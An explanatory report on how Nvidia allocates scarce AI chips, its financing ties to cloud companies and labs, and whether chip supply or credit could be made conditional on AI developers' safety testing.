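# Nvidia's allocation of scarce AI chips, its stakes in customers, and whether either could carry safety conditions

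## What Nvidia sells, who buys it, and what a safety condition would be

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the chips on which AI developers train large models. It started in the 1990s making graphics chips for computer games. In the three months to October 25, 2026, data centers brought in 93% of its revenue. It has often had more orders than chips. When that happens, it must decide how many chips each customer gets and when, which is usually called allocation. Nvidia has also become a major investor in the companies that buy its chips, and it guarantees some of their leases.

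AI developers need chips to train new models, so Nvidia might be able to make them meet safety conditions. Under such a condition, a developer's access to Nvidia's chips, credit or investment would depend on how it tests, secures or limits its models. Judging this idea or drafting a condition requires knowing what Nvidia ships and who it signs contracts with, since it often has no sales contract with the developer.

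### Chips, racks and training runs

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many simple calculations at the same time, while an ordinary processor does a few complicated ones quickly. Game makers wanted GPUs so they could color millions of pixels at once. GPUs also suit AI, because neural networks mostly multiply large grids of numbers, and those multiplications can be divided among thousands of small circuits.

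For the biggest jobs, customers now buy GPUs in rack-scale systems. Each is a cabinet about the size of a wardrobe that combines GPUs, the ordinary processors that feed them, cooling and cabling, with links fast enough for the GPUs to work like one large machine. Nvidia's newest is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 GPUs. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, a reprint of Nvidia's results announcement of November 17, 2026, such racks were by then running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, which all rent out computing.

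A training run is the continuous use of thousands of these chips, for weeks or months, to produce one AI model. Some rough arithmetic explains the thousands:

time = total operations ÷ (number of GPUs × operations per second on each GPU)

Suppose a run takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and a GPU sustains 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, both round numbers chosen for illustration. One GPU would need 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years. Twenty thousand GPUs, which fill about 280 racks, would need 58 days.

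Those 20,000 GPUs also have to be available at the same time. In each step of training, every GPU works on its own share of the data or the model, then they all exchange results so the next step can start from the same updated model. A lab that gets half its chips in March and the other half in September either waits until September or trains at half speed in the meantime. The delivery date can therefore matter to a lab as much as the price, and any leverage Nvidia has starts with its control over that date.

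The same racks also run finished models for paying users. In Nvidia's *NVDA Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), executives named OpenAI, Meta and the French developer Mistral as companies using an earlier 72-GPU system for both training and running models. This complicates drafting a condition on training, because an order for racks doesn't show how they will be used, which only their operators or users know.

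### From Nvidia to the lab

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, often rent computing capacity for training runs rather than buy it. They rent either from hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, most of which also design their own AI chips, or from neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda whose main business is renting out AI chips. The cloud company forecasts what it will need and later commits to buying it by placing a purchase order with Nvidia or with a company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips.

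In *Jensen Huang*, an interview with Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive at the time, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel outlined the manufacturing process. Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, which makes the processors and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. A contract manufacturer in Taiwan then assembles the racks. The racks go to the cloud company's data center, and the lab uses them remotely.

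On this route, Nvidia sells to the server maker, the server maker sells to the cloud company, and the cloud company rents to the lab, each under a separate contract. To bind the lab, Nvidia would have to require the server maker to put the condition in its contract with the cloud company, which would in turn have to put it in its contract with the lab. Nvidia signs neither of those two contracts. There is only one such contract if the cloud company buys directly from Nvidia, and none if the lab does. Each extra contract adds a company that has to accept the condition and then enforce it against its own customer, which it may not want to do.

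In its filing for the quarter to July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) separates direct customers, who buy from it, from indirect customers, who buy its products through another company. It lists cloud service providers and "AI model makers" as both, server makers only as direct customers, and "AI clouds", roughly the neoclouds, only as indirect customers. Nvidia doesn't publish how much it sells through each route, but its geographic figures suggest that a good part of its sales are to companies that pass the machines on. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for $27.0 billion of that quarter's $96.2 billion in revenue. In its *Segment Information* for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-center revenue from such customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

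The results announcement that TechPowerUp reprinted mentions wider access for Anthropic to Nvidia's chips "through cloud providers" and joint engineering work to suit future chips to Anthropic's models. Nvidia can therefore work closely with a lab without selling to it directly. Huang told Patel that the number of Nvidia engineers working with AI labs was "insane". Such close technical contact might help someone check whether a lab is meeting a safety condition, but it doesn't give Nvidia the right to cut off the lab's access to chips.

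### The latest quarter

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 25, up 103% from a year earlier. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of that. The company splits its data-center revenue in two, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the filing, gives $60.1 billion for hyperscalers and $47.5 billion for all other buyers. The two figures add up to Nvidia's own total. With the earlier quarters that Nvidia published in the same format, they look like this:

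| Quarter ending | Data-center revenue | Hyperscalers | All other buyers | Share of all other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 31% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

Sales to the second group nearly tripled in a year, while sales to hyperscalers rose by about 71%. On its August 2026 earnings call, Nvidia (2026) described the second group as neocloud, industrial and enterprise customers, so it includes both CoreWeave and, say, a drug company with its own supercomputer. Customers can also be reclassified. During the July quarter, Nvidia moved one company, which it didn't name, from the second group to the first because the company's business model had changed.

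Neither column shows what frontier labs use. Patel suggested that the people using the chips at a hyperscaler like Amazon are Anthropic, OpenAI and the other big labs. Huang said this premise was wrong. He had said earlier that most of the Nvidia chips at Amazon serve outside customers and, separately, that the world now has tens of thousands of AI companies. Nvidia's published split can't settle the disagreement because it shows who buys the chips, not who uses them. If a handful of labs use most of the chips, a safety condition aimed at them would affect most of Nvidia's business. If Huang was right, it would affect less, and Nvidia could afford it more easily.

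### Five ways Nvidia supports its customers

Nvidia also invests in companies that use its chips, or backs them with its credit. In a share purchase, it buys part of a lab or a cloud company. A letter of intent is a signed statement of planned terms that normally does not oblige either side to complete the deal. Under a credit guarantee, Nvidia promises to pay a lender or landlord if the customer does not. Under a backstop, Nvidia promises to rent, or pay for, computing capacity that a cloud company cannot sell to others. Under a revenue share, a cloud company gives Nvidia part of its rental income on top of the price of the chips.

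The last two can be part of one agreement. Under what Nvidia calls AI cloud agreements, a neocloud buys Nvidia's hardware and Nvidia commits to renting capacity from the neocloud. The neocloud can stop serving Nvidia whenever another customer offers a better rate, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as others use the capacity. If the arrangement meets certain criteria, Nvidia also collects a share of what those other customers pay.

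These forms of support can't sensibly be added into one total. A share purchase costs money once the deal closes, but a guarantee or a backstop may never cost anything, and a letter of intent may never lead to a deal. The support also doesn't always reflect independent demand for chips, since the customer may spend it on Nvidia's own products, an arrangement called circular financing. Huang explained to Patel that the labs had needed sums no venture capital fund would provide. Google and Amazon had provided such sums to Anthropic early on, and Anthropic had used their chips in return. Huang called Nvidia's absence from that deal his mistake.

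A neocloud that buys its racks from a server maker may have no purchase contract with Nvidia, but if Nvidia backstops the neocloud or guarantees its lease, the two have a financing agreement that could include a safety condition.

### The four parts of a safety condition

A safety condition is a term that makes chips, credit or investment depend on how an AI developer tests, secures or limits its models. To have any effect, it has to specify what the developer must do, who checks, what triggers a sanction, and what the sanction is.

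In an invented example, a lab rents 20,000 GPUs from a neocloud and has reserved another 20,000 for the following year. The rental contract requires the lab to give an outside testing organization 30 days with each new model before release, to test whether the model can break into computer networks without human help. The testing organization does the checking and sends the neocloud a short report confirming that the tests took place. The trigger is a release without that report. The sanction is that the neocloud gives the second block of GPUs to another customer until the report arrives.

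The condition would have little force without any one of its parts. Without the testers, the neocloud has only the lab's word. Without a defined trigger, the two companies will argue over whether anything has gone wrong. Both can see that a report is missing, but their lawyers could dispute for a year whether a model is unsafe. Without a sanction, the condition is only a request. The example is also modest, since it requires a test but doesn't specify what happens if the lab fails it. And because the neocloud depends on the lab's rent, it may prefer to ignore a breach. Nvidia would then need a second condition for the neocloud, with its own checker and sanction.

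The case for outside checks on AI models rests on incentives. A lab that tests its own model decides which results count as bad, and a bad result reduces its revenue and delays it against its rivals. If somebody steals or misuses the model, or if it acts in ways its makers did not intend, much of the harm falls on people outside the company who had no way to inspect the model. Chip supply is considered a possible place for such a check because chips are physical and countable, and because a lab needs them before it can build the model.

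Nvidia sells safety technology. In the October quarter it launched a platform that monitors AI agents from a separate chip and enforces security rules there, according to the announcement in TechPowerUp. Such a product protects whoever installs it, but it becomes a safety condition only if someone makes chip supply or funding depend on its use.

### Two views of Nvidia's position

One view is that Nvidia could use its control of supply to enforce safety conditions. A large training run needs thousands of chips at once, and Nvidia makes most of them and chooses the order of delivery. If a lab refused a reasonable safety test, Nvidia would deliver its chips later, and the lab would lose months to a rival that had agreed to the test. Nvidia wouldn't have to understand the test, because it could act on someone else's report. Its control of scarce components also supports the argument. By October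 2026 it had $390 billion in supply commitments, according to secwatch.observer's summary, and Huang had earlier agreed with Patel that commitments on this scale are hard for a competitor to match.

The opposing view is that Nvidia profits from every large training run on its chips and so will not use its position that way. Its gross margin in the October quarter was 74.8%, so canceling a $1 billion order would cost it roughly $750 million in gross profit. Investors also expect more growth. After Huang resigned in November 2026, Colette Kress, the finance chief and interim chief executive, promptly raised the growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to 75%, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. Nvidia also owns shares in several labs, and Huang described its policy toward them as support for everyone: "We don't pick winners." He was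 talking about investment, not safety, but a supplier with that policy would have to depart from its usual practice to turn a lab away.

The first view is mainly about what Nvidia could do and the second about what it would want to do, so both may be right. The shortage complicates the second view because, while other customers are waiting, Nvidia can sell them the chips it withholds from one lab and lose little revenue. It would lose far more from a condition that slowed every lab at once.

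## How scarce the chips are and what buyers can use instead

Nvidia has leverage over a lab on a given date if some other customer would take the chips it withholds, and if the lab can't get equal computing capacity elsewhere until much later. A refusal then costs the lab time:

delay = date of equal capacity from another source − date Nvidia would have delivered

A lab can easily absorb a two-week delay in getting chips, but it could miss a whole generation of models if the delay lasted a year. Nobody publishes the delay or the length of Nvidia's queue, so outsiders have to estimate both from signs that can each be misleading.

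### Signs of a shortage

Delivery times are the easiest evidence of scarcity to check, because any buyer can ask for a quote. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, collected quotes from resellers of Nvidia systems. One sales executive said server makers such as Dell were quoting 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro could ship certain models in about two weeks because it had bought stock in advance. A director at another reseller said business customers might wait eight to 12 months. None of these quotes was for a training cluster, though. A lab that wants 20,000 GPUs at once can't buy them from a reseller's stock, and an unfinished data center may delay it more than a lack of chips.

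Rental prices cover chips that are already running. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis modeled a one-year rental of the GB300, from the generation before Vera Rubin, at $6.75 per GPU-hour, compared with about $4.00 on a six-year contract. At those rates, the 58-day run on 20,000 GPUs in the earlier example would cost $188 million on the one-year rental and $111 million on the six-year contract. Part of the premium for the shorter rental pays the cloud company for the risk that rents will fall later. But Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals, some of which wanted the full contract price upfront, a term that an hourly rate leaves out. Most rental deals are also private, and SemiAnalysis sells price data and advice to the lenders who finance GPUs.

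Nvidia's inventory reached $32 billion in July 2026, but this isn't clear evidence that the chip shortage is easing. The total would be the same whether Nvidia lacked the last parts to finish its racks or lacked buyers for them, and it excludes whatever customers and server makers have in storage. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress attributed the increase to preparations for the Vera Rubin launch. At a gross margin of 75%, that quarter's products cost Nvidia about $24 billion, so the inventory equaled roughly four months of production costs.

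Nvidia also commits to buying wafers, memory and manufacturing capacity years ahead. These supply commitments rose to $390 billion in October 2026, from a reported $279 billion three months earlier. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. These numbers date from the results announcement on November 17, when Nvidia said its full quarterly report would follow in "the coming weeks" instead of the same day (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). They are worth checking against that report.

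Suppose Nvidia's revenue grows 75% from the $411 billion that analysts expected for the current fiscal year, at the margin of 72% to 73% that Kress forecast in August. Next year's products would then cost Nvidia just under $200 billion, so $390 billion would pay for about two years of them. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that some of the agreements run to the end of the decade. A commitment therefore reflects what Nvidia expected to sell when it signed, and if customers later buy less, it will indicate a surplus. Rising memory prices also increase the total without adding any chips.

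That leaves management's own estimate of unmet demand. In August 2026 Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, but that supply would limit growth to about 70%. When an analyst asked how fast revenue would grow without the constraint, Huang said only "a lot higher". Martin inferred the widely repeated shortfall of roughly $100 billion from the two growth rates. On a base of $411 billion, the 30-point gap is $123 billion. After Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75% in November, the same calculation gives $103 billion if customers' forecasts hadn't changed, though they may well have, since the forecasts aren't binding.

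### Where the bottleneck has been

In 2023 and 2024 the scarcest step in making AI chips was advanced packaging, in which TSMC mounts a processor and its memory side by side on a common base so data can move quickly between them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September 2023 that the company was short of packaging capacity, not of AI chips, and could meet about 80% of customers' needs.

By 2025 the constraint was data-center space and power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said late that year that he had chips he couldn't plug in because there weren't enough buildings ready. According to Nishball and colleagues, chip production became the limit in early 2026, followed by financing in the middle of the year, when neoclouds struggled to borrow. Lenders wanted a long contract backed by a hyperscaler, which most neoclouds couldn't offer.

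Nvidia's account was less orderly than this sequence. On the November 2025 earnings call, an analyst asked Huang whether power, financing, memory or chip manufacturing was the biggest bottleneck, and he said all of them were constraints, according to a summary by VectorShift, a software company. Asked again in August 2026 to rank them, he said the "entire supply chain is challenged". Memory was tight by then. Kress said its price had risen beyond Nvidia's expectations, and EconoTimes' *Micron, SK hynix Report Record Results as AI Memory Supply Remains Constrained* (2026) reported in late November that demand at SK hynix still exceeded supply. Huang didn't expect memory supply to overtake demand by 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Does Not Expect Memory Supply to Outrun Demand by 2029* (2026).

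Which input is scarce matters because Nvidia doesn't control them all. If chips are scarce, Nvidia decides who goes without. If power is scarce, a lab with no powered building loses nothing when Nvidia refuses it chips, and the utility or landlord has more say over its training run than Nvidia. If credit is scarce, Nvidia's guarantee may be worth more to a cloud company than a place in the queue for chips.

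### Shortage or surplus?

In November 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia faced a surplus rather than a shortage. Huang had told his finance team that the big cloud providers planned to use other chips, according to a summary of the reporting in *Nvidia's new boss is expected to rein in its AI financing* (Dina, 2026). That left Nvidia committed to buying more wafers and memory than it needed. *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) summarized another *Journal* article, which said that Nvidia's hardware had become too expensive even for major clouds and that Huang responded by financing smaller ones. The two summaries don't quite agree on the order of events. Tangermann presents the surplus as the reason for the financing, while Dina mentions it among the reasons Nvidia had begun to cut the financing back by the end of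 August.

Nvidia's public account didn't change. Kress told CNBC in November that hyperscalers wanted more of Nvidia's computing capacity (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Interim CEO Says Hyperscalers Still Want More Computing Capacity*, 2026). On the earnings call, she said Nvidia had secured its supply of memory and advanced packaging (Park, *No Problem Even If Jensen Leaves*, 2026). That was meant to reassure investors, but it would also be true of a company with too much memory.

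Sales are better evidence. Hyperscalers spent 23% more with Nvidia in the October quarter than in the July quarter, and in August Amazon's cloud business agreed to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Neither is consistent with customers suddenly leaving Nvidia. But quarterly revenue reflects decisions that customers made months earlier, while the *Journal*'s report was about what they planned to buy next.

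Both accounts could be accurate. A cloud company can be short of GPUs this winter and still plan to fill its 2028 data centers with its own chips. Nvidia's component orders extend that far ahead. Nvidia had also set price increases for the start of its next fiscal year, and some customers who would wait for a rack at the old price won't wait at the new one.

Huang's own remarks can support either reading. At a meeting in Berlin in October, he told neocloud executives that they weren't charging enough and that he didn't need them: "I could just give all this capacity to Elon!" The *Journal*'s sources were two executives who heard the remarks and one who was briefed on them. Huang seems to have had capacity to allocate and another buyer for it in Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI.

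Finished systems were probably still scarce in early December 2026, and the $100 billion is best read as a rough upper estimate of the shortage. Some of the unmet demand may have come from buyers who couldn't pay without Nvidia's credit. If Nvidia withheld chips from a lab and had to lend the next customer the money to buy them, refusing the lab would no longer be nearly free for Nvidia. The plans may change again, since Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive on November 23.

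Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, makes the more dramatic claim that roughly half of the chips Nvidia has sold are sitting in warehouses. The *Journal*'s reporting, which Tangermann treats as support, is weak evidence for this because it described wafers and memory that Nvidia had agreed to buy, while Zitron is talking about finished chips that customers have paid for. Nvidia's usual answer doesn't settle the matter either. Kress said in August that its hardware was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve", which doesn't cover chips that haven't been installed.

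Data-center power capacity gives a rough check on how much hardware is sitting in storage. Nvidia puts its revenue at about $25 billion per gigawatt of capacity for its Blackwell generation and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Vera Rubin accounted for $20 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue in the October quarter, according to Shilov, so the hardware sold that quarter would fill about 4 gigawatts. If half of it went into storage, about 2 gigawatts of expected new capacity would be missing every quarter, a gap large enough to look for in utility records and satellite images. Kress expected neoclouds alone to grow from about 3 gigawatts to 8 during 2026, which is hard to reconcile with half of the hardware sitting idle. Some chips do stay in storage for a while, as Nadella's did.

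Tangermann also passes on speculation that Nvidia created the shortage to keep prices high. As Tangermann and Dina summarize it, the *Journal* reported that Nvidia was looking for buyers for its surplus. This suggests that prices were high, but not that Nvidia was holding back finished chips.

### Why orders exceed needs

In a shortage, customers have a reason to order more than they need. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang analyzed this as a rationing game in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997). If the supplier divides scarce goods in proportion to orders, each buyer gets more by ordering more.

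Suppose a supplier has 100,000 GPUs, divides them in proportion to orders, and has two cloud companies as customers that each need 80,000. If both order what they need, each gets 50,000. If one doubles its order to 160,000, it gets about 66,700 and the other gets only 33,300. The other company then doubles its order, and both are back at 50,000. The supplier now sees orders for 320,000 GPUs and a shortfall of 220,000, when the real shortfall is 60,000. Once it expands production to 160,000, both companies have what they need and the orders for the other 160,000 disappear.

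AI labs can inflate forecasts of demand without meaning to. A lab that wants 20,000 GPUs may ask three neoclouds for a quote. If each includes the lab's request in its forecast to Nvidia, the forecasts will together include 60,000 GPUs for that lab.

The same paper explains the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely the further a company is from the final customer. Suppose a neocloud rents out 100 racks' worth of capacity a month on new contracts, then 110. It takes this for a trend and orders 120 racks. The next month its customers again want 110, but it has 10 left over, so it orders 100. Its orders have fallen by 17%, although final demand hasn't fallen. TSMC and the memory makers are even further from the labs, so a small change in what labs want can become a large surplus of wafers. This is one possible explanation for the change from the August forecasts to the glut that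 the *Journal* reported.

Deposits and binding purchase orders make it expensive for buyers to pad their orders, and some ways of dividing supply also discourage padding. In *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999), Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere showed that buyers have no reason to exaggerate if the supplier divides scarce capacity equally and gives nobody more than they ordered. How much buyers pad the forecasts they give Nvidia depends on its rule for choosing among them. Nvidia's August estimate of demand came from forecasts, and Kress and Huang didn't reveal how many of those forecasts had become orders.

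### Rival chips

If Nvidia refused to sell a lab new chips, the lab's quickest substitute would be to rent Nvidia GPUs that a cloud company had already installed, unless the cloud company refused too. Renting them was expensive in mid-2026, for the reasons SemiAnalysis gave, but it required no new software.

Google's tensor processing units, or TPUs, are the best-established alternative for training. Google trains its Gemini models on them and rents them to others. In October 2025 Anthropic announced it would use up to one million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. The same month Amazon said it had nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips running in a project built for Anthropic, and expected Anthropic to be using more than a million by the end of 2025. So at least one frontier lab doesn't depend on Nvidia alone.

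AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor in GPUs, sells to anyone. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, the first of them in the second half of 2026. AMD was willing to pay heavily for the business, and gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each if the deployment and AMD's share price reached certain targets. Also in October 2025, OpenAI announced 10 gigawatts of chips of its own design, to be developed with the chip company Broadcom. In August 2026 Nvidia put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to Nvidia hardware at about 12 gigawatts. If OpenAI and its suppliers carried out all these plans in full, Nvidia would supply about 43 percent of the 28 gigawatts.

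Huang doubts that this amounts to a trend. He told Patel that Anthropic was a special case because of its early funding from Google and Amazon, so on his account Anthropic chose its chips more because of money than technical merit. In August an analyst pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both designing chips, and that OpenAI claimed its chip, Jalapeño, was better than Blackwell. Huang replied that many such chips only run finished models for one cloud or service, whereas Nvidia's do every stage of the work and are available in every cloud.

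He has a point about training, since a chip that can only run trained models won't replace the GPUs in a training run. But it may free some GPUs for training if the lab has been using them to serve its users. Even if Anthropic is a special case, it is one of the few companies that a safety condition would have to bind. A condition that slowed OpenAI and left Anthropic free to train on TPUs would mainly move business from OpenAI to Anthropic.

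Rival chips are also scarce. TSMC makes TPUs, Trainium and AMD's GPUs as well as Nvidia's, and all of them need the same kind of memory from the same three companies. Nvidia has already reserved part of that supply through its $390 billion in commitments. A lab that Nvidia turned away would have to wait for another company's chips, perhaps behind that company's own projects.

### How long a switch would take

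A lab that trains only on Nvidia's chips has written much of its software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. To switch to other chips, its engineers would have to rewrite the parts they tuned for Nvidia's, then test whether a model learns as well on the new ones. A reasonable guess is that this work would take three to nine months. The lab can look for capacity on the new chips at the same time, so the switch would take as long as the slower of the two jobs.

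Capacity is usually slower. OpenAI's deal with AMD allowed nine to 15 months between the announcement and the first deployment. A new chip takes longer still. OpenAI and Broadcom had worked together for about 18 months before they announced their plans, with the first racks due in the second half of 2026, which makes more than two years in all. From these intervals one can make rough estimates:

| The lab's situation | What it has to do | Time to equal capacity |
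|---|---|---|
| Already trains on TPUs or Trainium, with enough under contract | Move chips from serving users to training | Weeks to 3 months |
| Already trains on them, but needs more | Wait for a cloud company to install them | 6 to 15 months |
| Trains only on Nvidia | Rewrite software while waiting for capacity | 9 to 18 months |
| Wants to use its own new chip | Design, manufacture and install it | 2 to 3 years |

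A refusal by Nvidia delays a lab by the time a rival needs to deliver, minus the time the lab would have waited for Nvidia anyway. If a rival can deliver in 12 months and Nvidia's queue is six months long, the delay is six months. A longer queue at Nvidia can therefore weaken its threat to refuse, unless its rivals' queues grow as well. They probably would, because Nvidia and its rivals all rely on TSMC and the same memory makers.

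A lab that trains only on Nvidia's chips would probably still lose most of a year if Nvidia withheld them, which is a serious threat when rivals release new models every few months. But Nvidia may not be able to use that threat twice. A lab that has spent nine months moving its software to TPUs can move its next training run in weeks, and other labs would have good reason to start the same work before Nvidia threatened them.

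## How Nvidia decides who gets chips first

To delay a lab, Nvidia would have to move it, or the cloud company that serves it, back in the queue. Huang has described the queue as almost automatic. If that's accurate, a safety condition would require a kind of decision Nvidia doesn't make now. But if Nvidia already makes exceptions for commercial reasons, it could make one for safety reasons too.

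### The stated rule

Huang gave the fullest account of how Nvidia allocates scarce chips in an April 2026 interview with Patel. He rejected Patel's suggestion that Nvidia spread them around to make sure neoclouds existed. According to Huang, Nvidia first works out a forecast with each customer, because chips and data centers both take a long time to build. The forecast doesn't reserve any chips. Until the customer places a purchase order, Huang said, "all the talking in the world won't make a difference." Nvidia then fills orders first in, first out. If a customer's data center isn't ready or is still waiting for components, Nvidia may serve another customer first to avoid slowing its own output.

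Patel asked whether the highest bidder ever gets the chips. "We never do that," Huang said, calling it a bad business practice. He said Nvidia sets a price, customers decide whether to pay it, and Nvidia keeps to the price it quoted even if demand "goes through the roof".

Two years earlier he had described the policy less precisely. "We allocate fairly," he said on an earnings call in February 2024, adding that Nvidia tried "to avoid allocating unnecessarily" (Robison, 2024, *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*). The second phrase probably refers to customers with unfinished data centers, so that exception seems to be an old one. But fairness and first in, first out can give very different results. In the earlier example, where two cloud companies each need 80,000 GPUs and only 100,000 are available, an even split gives each company 50,000, while first in, first out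 gives 80,000 to whichever ordered first and 20,000 to the other. First in, first out also encourages customers to order early, perhaps before they know what they need.

Huang also said in 2024 that the large cloud companies knew Nvidia's product plans, the timing, the quantities "and of course allocation". That sounds more like an agreed delivery plan than a queue. Nvidia may have changed its practice since, or the cloud companies may use the plan to place orders early.

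Nvidia doesn't appear to have published an allocation policy, so the rule depends on Huang's word, and he seems to take a personal interest in applying it. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* says he has always closely watched how the chips were divided among cloud customers. Nvidia announced his resignation on November 12, 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that the board later voted unanimously to bring him back. A safety condition that depended on his goodwill would have been in doubt for the eleven days between his resignation and the vote.

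### Where Nvidia still chooses

Nvidia has to order wafers and memory long before it receives firm orders for the finished chips. When customers' forecasts add up to more than it can supply, as they did in August 2026, it has to decide which ones to believe. It has good reason to give more weight to a forecast from a neocloud with a five-year Microsoft contract than to one from a neocloud with no signed tenants, even if both forecast the same number of GPUs.

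Nvidia also influences who orders first. Later in the interview, while defending sales to China, Huang told Patel that American labs are the first to hear about Nvidia's newest technology and get the "first chance to buy it". Nvidia could strictly follow first in, first out and still favor these labs, because hearing about a product earlier lets them order it earlier.

A purchase order is normally an offer to buy, which the seller can accept, decline or answer with a smaller quantity or a later date. Huang didn't tell Patel what makes Nvidia accept an order, or whether a customer's place in line depends on when it sent the order, when Nvidia accepted it or when a deposit arrived. The customer also has to be able to pay. Joe Kaiser, an investor in AI infrastructure, told Gioino (2026), in *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'*, that lenders finance CoreWeave's projects because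 they know Nvidia's backstop is behind them. A neocloud like CoreWeave may need Nvidia's credit support to place an order at all.

Many neoclouds buy through a server maker, so when they get chips depends on two decisions. Nvidia decides when the server maker gets its chips, and the server maker decides which of its customers gets the finished racks. Huang's rule covers only the first decision. A lab that rents from the neocloud isn't one of the buyers being ranked in either decision.

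Readiness probably gives Nvidia the most room for judgment. Suppose it has 30,000 GPUs to ship in March and three cloud companies have each ordered 20,000:

| Customer | Date of order | Strictly first in, first out | If Nvidia judges A's building to be late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | May | 20,000 | 0 |
| B | June | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| C | July | 0 | 10,000 |

If A's building is judged late, A loses its entire shipment. Huang didn't say who makes that judgment, or whether A would be first in line for the next batch. He repeated the exception six months later, at a question session in Berlin in October 2026. Nick Patience, a technology analyst, asked him about Europe's energy problems, and Huang replied that Nvidia's systems are standard, so if one site is delayed, the computing capacity goes somewhere else.

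The exception might be the easiest place to introduce a safety condition. Nvidia already withholds chips from a building without power or cooling. It could do the same for a building that doesn't protect the models inside it from theft, and no other customer would lose its place in line. But the commercial reason for withholding chips wouldn't apply, because chips in a badly secured building still work, while chips without power earn nobody any money.

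### What customers and rivals have reported

Reports of how Nvidia has treated customers vary a lot in quality. The best evidence is a document written at the time, followed by the account of a named person who was present. The reliability of an anonymous report depends on the news outlet's judgment, and that of a denial depends on the speaker's knowledge and motives.

In the prospectus for its March 2025 stock market listing, CoreWeave described itself as among the first cloud companies to offer several generations of Nvidia's chips, and as the first to make the GB200 NVL72, a 72-GPU rack, generally available. Companies have to be careful about such claims in a prospectus, though they also select claims that make them look good. The prospectus shows that CoreWeave got chips early but doesn't explain why. CoreWeave may have had its buildings ready sooner than larger rivals, which would fit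 Huang's rule, or Nvidia may have wanted it to succeed.

Huang himself gave some support to the second explanation. He told Patel that CoreWeave wouldn't exist without Nvidia's help and that Nscale and Nebius, two other neoclouds, wouldn't be where they are. When Patel asked how this was compatible with not giving neoclouds priority, Huang answered that such companies come to Nvidia with a business plan and expertise, and that Nvidia invests if they need money to get started. His answer explains the funding but not the order of delivery. His remarks are still useful evidence, because he has more reason than anyone to play down any favoritism.

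The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported in 2023 that Nvidia had been asking cloud companies who their end customers were. There are at least two possible reasons. If one lab had asked three clouds for a quote, Nvidia would need the lab's name to avoid counting the same demand three times. Nvidia could also use the names to favor clouds whose tenants it liked. Whatever the reason, the answers would tell Nvidia which labs were waiting for its chips, even if it had no contractual right to approve a cloud's tenants. Nvidia would need that information to apply a safety condition through a cloud company.

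The best-known story is about a dinner that Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, had with Huang and Elon Musk. In September 2024 Ellison described it as "Oracle and me and Elon begging Jensen for GPUs", as quoted in TweakTown's *Larry Ellison, Elon Musk, and Jensen Huang had dinner*. He said they pleaded with Huang to take more of their money. Huang told Patel that the dinner took place and was wonderful, but denied that anyone had begged. He said the two men only needed to place an order.

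The two witnesses, Ellison and Huang, disagree. Ellison was telling a funny story to an audience, and "begging" may have been an exaggeration. Huang had a reason to deny it, because if a customer can improve its position over dinner, Nvidia isn't running a plain queue. His alternative isn't fully convincing either, because two of Nvidia's biggest customers hardly needed to be told that an order gets them a place in line during a shortage. One detail of Ellison's story does fit Huang's account, since an offer of more money apparently didn't settle the matter. Neither man has said whether anyone's delivery date changed afterward.

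Internal Nvidia emails, reported by CNBC in June 2024, describe Musk moving H100s, the leading AI chip at the time, between his companies. According to a December 2023 memo, he was redirecting 12,000 H100s meant for his carmaker, Tesla, to his social network, X, and Tesla would get X's later deliveries in exchange. Musk replied publicly that Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. Fortune later reported that Musk had risked angering Tesla's shareholders by giving xAI chips that should have gone to training Tesla's self-driving software.

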